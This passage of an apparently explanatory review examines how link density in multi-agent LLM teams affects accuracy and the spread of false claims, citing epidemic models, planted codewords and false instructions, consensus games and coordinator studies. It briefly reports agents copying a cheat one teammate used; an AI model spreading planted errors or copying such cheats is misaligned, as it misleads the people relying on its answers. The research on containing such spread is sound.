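| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None | None |

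Giving some agents more links than others doesn't help in the last case. A graph's largest eigenvalue is never smaller than its average degree, so if every agent has at least 16 links, the eigenvalue is at least 16. No graph can therefore meet both limits once q exceeds 0.52.

These inputs are illustrative, and a τ of 0.12 is low for a debate, where agents usually send every answer to every neighbour in every round, so a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour at least once. If τ is 1, a team with 16 links per agent stays below the threshold only if q is less than 1/16.

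The threshold is also less sharp than it appears in the table, because some errors spread widely below it and most errors above it still die out. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a claim 500 times at each setting and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents repeated it. With q at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links, where the growth factor is 0.64, and in 19.6% at 30 links, where it is 1.2.

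The lower limit matters only if every agent has to be right individually, for instance because each will act on its own conclusion. If the team needs a single answer, the 32 agents can vote without communicating. By the same formula, that vote is right 95.8% of the time, and a false claim can't spread because the agents aren't linked. This model therefore gives no reason to add links to a team that votes.

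### What if senders or readers have a fixed budget?

The upper limit assumes that each new link adds exposure without weakening existing links. Suppose instead that a mistaken agent exposes others to the claim b times in total, however many readers it has. It then produces q × b new agents that repeat it, so the growth factor doesn't depend on density. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for every graph in which each agent has at least one reader.

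The growth factor is then safe in every graph if q × b is below 1, and removing links doesn't lower it if q × b is above 1, so there is no middle range of density to look for. Density can still affect how far an error spreads. In simulations with a fixed budget and a growth factor of 1.2, 15.8% to 28.2% of runs led to an outbreak, depending on the degree.

The same budget would have to cover true answers. If each agent sends b messages in total, each also receives b on average, so adding links would not give agents more signals to combine. The accuracy requirement would also stop depending on density.

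Few real teams limit senders in this way. In a debate, the software copies each message in full to every reader, however many there are. An agent that writes separately to chosen teammates, as in a Claude Code team, comes closer to having a fixed budget.

However, readers have limited attention. On a complete graph of 32 agents, a false claim from one neighbour competes with 30 other messages in the reader's context. Suppose an agent with k neighbours adopts a claim from any one of them with probability a/k. A sender with k readers then produces τ × a new repeaters, which again does not depend on density. The effect of density therefore depends on how much less persuasive a message becomes when the reader receives others with it.

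Two experiments allow a rough estimate. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a random codeword in one of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They fitted a similar epidemic model and estimated the chance that an agent picks up the codeword from one neighbour in a round. That chance was 0.92 in a one-way chain, where each agent has at most one reader, and 0.37 in the complete graph, where each has four. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports a growth factor for teams of six agents under attack, defined as an agent's total chance of adopting a claim from all its neighbours, averaged over the team. This factor was 0.86 in a ring and 1.13 in the complete graph.

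The next table multiplies Xie and colleagues' estimates by the number of readers to make them comparable. Each of the last two columns shows what the complete graph's figure would be if the sparser graph's figure were correct and one of the two assumptions held exactly.

| | Sparser graph | Complete graph | Predicted with fixed exposure per link | Predicted with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
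| Codeword, five agents | 0.92 | 1.48 | 3.68 | 0.92 |
| False claims, six agents | 0.86 | 1.13 | 2.15 | 0.86 |

Both results lie between the two predictions, closer to the fixed-budget one. Extra links increased the spread of errors, but much less than proportionally. Xie and colleagues also fitted their model to runs with planted false instructions. The fitted chance of an error spreading across each link was again higher in chains (0.59 and 0.99) than in densely linked teams (0.27 and 0.36).

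The data for such a comparison are weak. Repeating a codeword is not the same as believing a claim, and Xie and colleagues estimated two unknowns from only a few points on each curve. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* has inconsistent figures, including two different growth factors, 0.34 and 0.04, for the same team without an attack.

The chance of adoption may also depend on the share of peers who agree, in which case no single value of q describes it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed with them on questions such as whether they valued green energy. The agents mostly kept their opinion until disagreement reached a certain level, then switched sharply. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could switch when a minority did.

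Under such a rule, dense links could protect a team from a lone error. One mistaken agent is half of each neighbour's peers on a cycle, but only 3% of each neighbour's peers on a complete graph of 32 agents. The same links would spread an error quickly once enough agents shared it. But the agents in this experiment saw only percentages, with no arguments. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat that only one of six teammates had used, so a method that looks useful can spread even when few agents have adopted it.

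### What did the test with grok-4.3 measure?

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3. Each agent had two neighbours (a cycle), four neighbours, or five (the complete graph). The 36 tasks were made-up questions with two possible answers. One agent started with the wrong answer and reported it to its neighbours, with a displayed reliability of 80%.

Each of the other agents had a private source that gave the right answer. The six positions in the team had source reliabilities of 74%, 78%, 80%, 82%, 86% and 90%, and the researchers rotated these so that every agent had each value equally often. The rule was to follow the more reliable source and answer "unsure" if the sources were equally reliable. In 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped.

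| Neighbours per agent | Agents that adopted the claim in the first step | Share of exposed agents that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

Two of the six private sources are less reliable than 80%, so a third of exposed agents should adopt the claim. The model followed the rule in all 420 decisions, so the average first-step results are exactly k/3.

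The final column is also predictable. On the complete graph, the claim converts both agents with weak sources, unless it starts with one of them, in which case it converts only the other. On average it converts 5/3 of the other five agents, or 33%. The cycle's 20% is the expected result if the two agents with weak sources are neighbors. From two of the six starting positions, the claim starts with one of the pair and converts the other. From two more, it starts next to the pair and converts both. From the last two, the agents on each side are better informed and the claim doesn't spread. The average is one of the other five agents.

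The experiment therefore shows that grok-4.3 can apply a simple rule, and Niu and colleagues describe it as a test of following instructions. It doesn't measure how easily the model would believe a false claim on its own. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced three smaller models more than professional status did. Displayed reliability therefore probably matters in ordinary debates too, though less mechanically.

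The test also does not show whether honest messages weaken the effect of a false one. Each agent answered once, when the false claim first reached it, and read only the neighbours that had just adopted the claim. So in the first step, every exposed agent read a single report, regardless of density. In a real debate on the complete graph, each would also have read four honest answers.

The threshold can also overestimate how far an error will spread, as it does in the small team. There, the false claim could never convert more than two other agents, because the rest all had sources at least as reliable as the false report. Yet with one exposure per link and a q of 1/3, the growth factor is above 1 at degrees 4 and 5, which should mean that an error spreads widely.

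### What happens to the lower limit when errors are correlated?

The 16-link requirement assumes independent signals, which copies of one model don't provide. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how little correlation it takes to miss the 90% target, if the share of right answers is treated as normally distributed. When signals are right 65% of the time, 32 fully connected agents miss the target once the average correlation ρ exceeds about 0.03. If ρ exceeds about 0.06, no number of agents can reach it.

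Measured correlations are much higher. The nine models Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time.

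Correlation also changes which densities are worth considering. If ρ is 0.39, an agent with two neighbours combines the equivalent of 1.7 independent signals, compared with 2.0 for four neighbours and only 2.4 for all 31. Most of the benefit comes from the first few links, while the growth factor can keep rising with each new one. If a team of similar models has a good compromise between accuracy and safety, it is probably at a much lower density than the 0.52 to 0.77 in Niu and colleagues' example.

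Communication can make agents' votes more correlated. When Batra and colleagues had three agents debate for twelve rounds, the three votes became nearly equivalent to one independent vote. Agents that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds stayed considerably more independent. In the voting model, agents combine their signals once, before they have influenced each other, so the model describes only the first exchange of a debate.

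### What does a growth factor miss?

An error can reach most of a team even when these models predict that it will die out. Xie and colleagues derive a threshold much like that of Niu and colleagues. A small error should grow if β × λ > δ, where β is the chance that an agent picks it up from one neighbour in a round, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a round. In a one-way chain, λ is zero because no message can return to an earlier agent, so the formula predicts that an error will die out. Yet in Xie and colleagues' chain, a single pass was enough to spread the error, and an average of 92% of the agents had repeated the codeword by the last round.

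The growth factor is also the same wherever the error begins, although the starting point can heavily affect how far the error spreads. In both star-shaped systems that Xie and colleagues tested, an error planted at the hub spread to all the agents, but infection rates were 10% and 16% when the error was planted at an outer agent.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) applies the epidemic approach to preferences instead of false claims. Three copies of a DeepSeek model judged one another's answers, and each adjusted its reasoning style towards what its judge preferred. Liu concludes that preferences fade along a chain but "cascade" when all agents are connected, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influences is 1.39.

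That conclusion depends on how Liu sets up the matrix, which counts each agent's influence on itself as 1. As Liu acknowledges, this makes the eigenvalue exceed 1 whenever the agents influence one another at all. Without those entries, the eigenvalue is 0.39, which would normally mean that the effect dies out. Much of the measured influence may also be noise. Judges that decided by coin flip shifted preferences by an average of 0.134, compared with 0.202 for the real judges, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.18).

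Despite these weaknesses, the growth factor formula is useful for finding ways to contain errors without removing links. In the example with 32 agents, no graph meets both limits when q is 2/3. If half the agents had already checked the claim and remembered the correction, q would fall to 1/3, and 16 to 24 links would meet both limits.

Xie and colleagues tested software that splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and sends the message back for rewriting if a claim contradicts something already confirmed. In one densely linked team, the strictest version lowered the estimated chance of an agent adopting a planted error through any one link from 0.26 to 0.05. The share of agents that ended up repeating the error fell from 76% to 8%, with every link still in place.

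## Which tasks need dense communication?

Any agent might answer an exam question correctly on its own, which is why a vote taken without communication is hard to improve on through debate. Such a vote helps little when each agent has only some of the relevant facts, or when the team fails unless all its members make the same choice. Agents then have to communicate, but they don't necessarily need many links between them.

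### When each agent has part of the answer

Psychologists call a group decision a "hidden profile" when the facts every member knows favour a wrong option, and only facts that members hold separately reveal the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, assembled 65 such problems for language models. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill.

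Each agent also has one fact of its own. These facts are that the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice, but the agents must combine the first two facts to rule out the bridge and the last two to rule out the tunnel.

On three problems of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, so a vote would almost always have been wrong. Discussion raised their accuracy to 23.3%, but agents that had all the facts from the start scored 73.3%. Groups of people improved from 12.5% to 38.5% with discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Across all 65 problems and 15 models, teams averaged 30.1% and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

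The agents could use a missing fact once someone mentioned it, but they rarely tried to find out what the others knew. They agreed too early, as dense communities do in Zollman's simulations, although here team members already had the evidence they neglected. More discussion didn't solve the problem, and larger groups did worse. A simple protocol that structured the discussion did help. *Consilience* (2026) likewise argues for controlling a discussion as it unfolds, by deciding when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a claim or stop.

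*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger teams on computing tasks. The data was split among 2 to 100 agents, which decided for themselves what to share, and every agent had to submit the complete answer. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent's data can affect any part of the answer.

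DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three models, had an average success rate of 62% on the simplest tasks and 12% on the hardest, where no team of 50 or more agents succeeded. With GPT-OSS-120B, splitting the data between just two agents reduced the success rate by 15% to 49% relative to one agent with all the data.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek's partial score on the simplest tasks was 88%, well above its success rate. But that score counts agents whose answers were close to correct, so it doesn't directly measure what information they received.

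When information is divided among agents, each fact needs a path to an agent that can use it, and a sparse graph can provide those paths. Suppose ten agents each hold a 1,000-token report. In a complete graph, where every agent reads all the other reports, the team processes 90,000 tokens in one round. In a star, one agent acts as the hub, reads the other nine reports, and sends each of the other agents a 100-token conclusion, for a total of 9,900 tokens over two rounds. The complete graph saves a round and gives nine more agents a chance to notice something the hub overlooked. But it doesn't help if the reports together are too long for one agent to read, because every agent still has to read all of them.

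### When all agents must make the same choice

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares tasks in which information has to travel different distances. In graph colouring, each agent picks a colour different from its neighbours'. In the consensus task, the whole team has to agree. The teams had 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents, and all used the same language model. The sparse graphs included small-world graphs, scale-free graphs (in which a few hubs have many links) and Delaunay graphs (which link nearby points on a plane). The table shows the results for 100 agents.

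| Graph | Colouring score (out of 1) | Consensus | Rounds used for consensus | Tokens used for consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 0.98 | Failed | 15 | 10.7 million |
| Scale-free | 0.97 | Failed | 11 | 5.7 million |
| Delaunay | 0.81 | Failed | 19 | 18.3 million |
| Complete | Not reported | Succeeded | 3 | 2.6 million |

Colouring works on sparse graphs because an agent can learn everything it needs from its neighbours. On a complete graph, 100 agents would need 100 different colours. Consensus depends on agents that may be many steps away, and agents reached it consistently only on the complete graph. They also used the fewest tokens there, because they finished in three rounds. Four agents on a small-world graph also reached consensus, but the round limit shows that all four were directly linked.

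Teams on sparse graphs failed even though information had time to cross the graph and return, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure. The round limit was 2D + 1, where D is the longest of the shortest paths between agents. If every agent had adopted and passed on the choice of the lowest-numbered agent it had heard of, the whole team would have agreed after D rounds. On the small-world graph of 100 agents, that would have taken seven of the 15 rounds. The agents apparently failed to relay and combine what they heard, a problem that doesn't arise when everyone can see everyone else's choice.

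More links did not help with every task. When agents had to pair up, the complete graph of 50 agents scored 0.24 and the scale-free graph 0.68. Each agent in the complete graph had 49 possible partners, and the team had only three rounds instead of 11. When the team had to elect a single leader, Orogat and colleagues found that the complete graph succeeded only with very small teams, yet they recommend dense graphs for this task. They ran each setting once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

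A stronger model can reach consensus on a sparse graph. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents choose between red and blue for up to 50 rounds. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if all 36 agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if they agreed on the other, and nothing if they failed to agree. Agents could always see their neighbours' colours, and the researchers varied who received each agent's messages.

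On a graph with a few well-connected hubs, six open models reached consensus in 63 of 180 games when messages went to everyone, and in none of 180 when messages went only to neighbours. Two models accounted for most of the 63 successes: Qwen 2.5 3B reached consensus in all 30 of its games and Mistral Large in 28 of 30. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached consensus in all 30 games with messages only to neighbours and in 28 of 30 with no messages. The researchers did not test it with messages to everyone.

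ChatGPT's agents stuck to their own preference less often than the others did. They also passed on news from beyond their immediate neighbours, for example that there was a larger blue group further away. The sparse teams in the consensus task seem to have lacked this kind of relaying.

The arrangement of the links still mattered. In a graph of nine tight groups of four, each joined to the next, ChatGPT agents reached agreement in 18 of 30 games with messages to neighbours and in none without messages. That graph has a density of about 9%, compared with 11% for the graph with hubs, so density can explain little of the difference between their results. As in the simulations of conformity, tight groups can keep their own choice indefinitely.

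In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found the same kind of fragmentation in a naming game. They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on Mason and Watts's eight networks, which differ in path length and clustering but not in density. The game ran for up to 1,600 rounds. In each round, two linked agents chose from ten letters, gaining 100 points if their choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last two, five or ten interactions.

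The next table compares the four networks with short paths to the four with longer paths or tighter clusters. A run "settled" when the number of letters in use stopped changing much, even if several remained.

| Interactions remembered | Networks | Pairs that matched at the end | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Short paths | 99.6% | 419 |
| 2 | Clustered | 94.2% | 926 |
| 10 | Short paths | 85.2% | 615 |
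| 10 | Clustered | 89.1% | 190 |

With long memories, the clustered networks settled quickly, but on several letters. Most pairs can match even when the team as a whole disagrees. For example, if two groups of eight use different letters and only two of the 24 links run between them, 92% of interactions succeed. Agents that bridged different parts of a network succeeded less often than others because they saw conflicting choices. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, probably because agents kept considering outdated choices.

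In these games, unlike in Zollman's simulations of treatments, no choice of letter or colour is better than another, so early agreement can't be a mistake and the speed of a complete graph is an advantage.

### When watching others changes what agents do

Agents can influence each other without sending messages. Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play six games for 20 rounds each, with 0 to 90 one-way links between them. A link let one agent see another's past actions, but not its payoffs. The 1,080 runs included further tests of how links were arranged and when agents received information. The researchers measured the group's total payoff, giving slightly less weight to later rounds.

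| Game | What is best for the group | Payoff with no links | Payoff with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown option (a "bandit" game) | Everyone switches to a better option once someone has tried it | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing a sum | Ten guesses add up to a hidden number | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | All ten take a risk together | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Everyone contributes to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
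| Public goods with a threshold | Contributions reach a minimum, which unlocks a reward | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Six of the ten go to the bar | 192 | 125 |

More observation improved the results in the first two games, made no clear difference in the stag hunt, and reduced the group's payoff in the other three. In the public goods game, each token an agent contributed returned half a token to that agent and five to the group. Agents that saw others contributing little tended to contribute less. The group earned 72% of the maximum payoff with no links and 43% with all links.

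In the bar game, agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do. If many agents see a crowded bar and stay home the next time, they leave it empty. With all 90 links, the group earned slightly less than the 128 it would have earned if everyone had always stayed home.

The unknown-option game resembles the choice between treatments in Zollman's model. In the game, one option always paid 10, while the other paid 24 but cost 8 to try. Adding links raised the payoff from 89% to 99% of the maximum. Rearranging 40 links changed the payoff by less than 2%.

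But the game doesn't test whether sparse links protect exploration. The better option always gave the same reward, so bad luck could never make it look worse. Every agent also received a summary of the best reward anyone had found, whether or not it had links to other agents. The whole group therefore learned of a discovery at every density, and the links only showed agents how many others were acting on it.

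The arrangement of links mattered more in the three games where observation was harmful. With 40 links, two groups joined by a narrow bridge earned 13% to 33% less than the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari suggest that harmful habits became established within each group and too little outside information came in to correct them. They tested only one model, and a stronger one might respond differently to seeing others contribute little.

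### Does a coordinator explain the gains better than density?

Many practical tasks, such as searching the web or repairing software, take a long series of actions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared four kinds of team with a single agent on six sets of such tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, all the agents debated with one another. In the third, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. The fourth was a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct links between the workers. All systems had the same total computing budget.

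The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | All debate | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Whether the work could be divided mattered more than how the team communicated. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while another followed the news, and every kind of team beat the single agent. In Minecraft, making an object took a few steps in a fixed order. A team with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the object, although only the third job was necessary.

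On the sixth set, which involved tasks at a computer's command line, the single agent succeeded 34% of the time and the team with a coordinator succeeded 28% of the time. The command-line and software tests used only 20 problems each, too few to establish differences of a few percentage points.

The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold with separate agents, 7.8-fold when all agents debated, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't count wrong answers, so they don't necessarily show that a coordinator contains errors best. The study reports that the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

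The ratios are even lower for most teams when calculated from average success rates on the finance, office, web and planning tasks. Separate agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent. The ratio was 0.98 for debating teams, 1.01 for teams with a coordinator and 1.03 for hybrid teams. In the study's statistical model, which controlled for other features of the teams, the error-growth figures also didn't significantly predict success (p = 0.66).

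The separate agents are also a weaker baseline than an independent vote, because the program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a majority vote. Some of the benefit of communicating may therefore come from having any way to choose between conflicting results.

Other results suggest that checking does help. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked separately, 11.2% when they all debated, and 8.3% when they had a coordinator, even though teams with a coordinator had fewer links than debating teams. When the workers in a team with a coordinator were also linked directly to each other, the rate of misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. This suggests that density isn't responsible for the benefits.

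*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a formal explanation based on checking. Suppose n agents each do a separate part of a task, with the same chance of error. If any uncorrected error ruins the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, that limit falls to n(1 − d) times. To cut the reported growth from 17.2 to 4.4, the coordinator would have to catch about 74% of errors.

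The reported figures don't fit this model, however. The main experiments used at most four agents, so errors could grow by at most a factor of four under the model, even without any checking. The figure of 17.2 must therefore measure something other than the failure rate in the formula.

A further test on web research mixed stronger and weaker models. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This casts doubt on how much the coordinator's ability matters. If checking were the main source of the gains, a stronger coordinator should probably have made more difference.

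In the existing comparison, debating agents also checked each other's work, so the teams differed in both the amount of checking and the number of links. Separating the two explanations would require comparing teams with the same links, some with a coordinator that checks the work and others with one that only passes it on.
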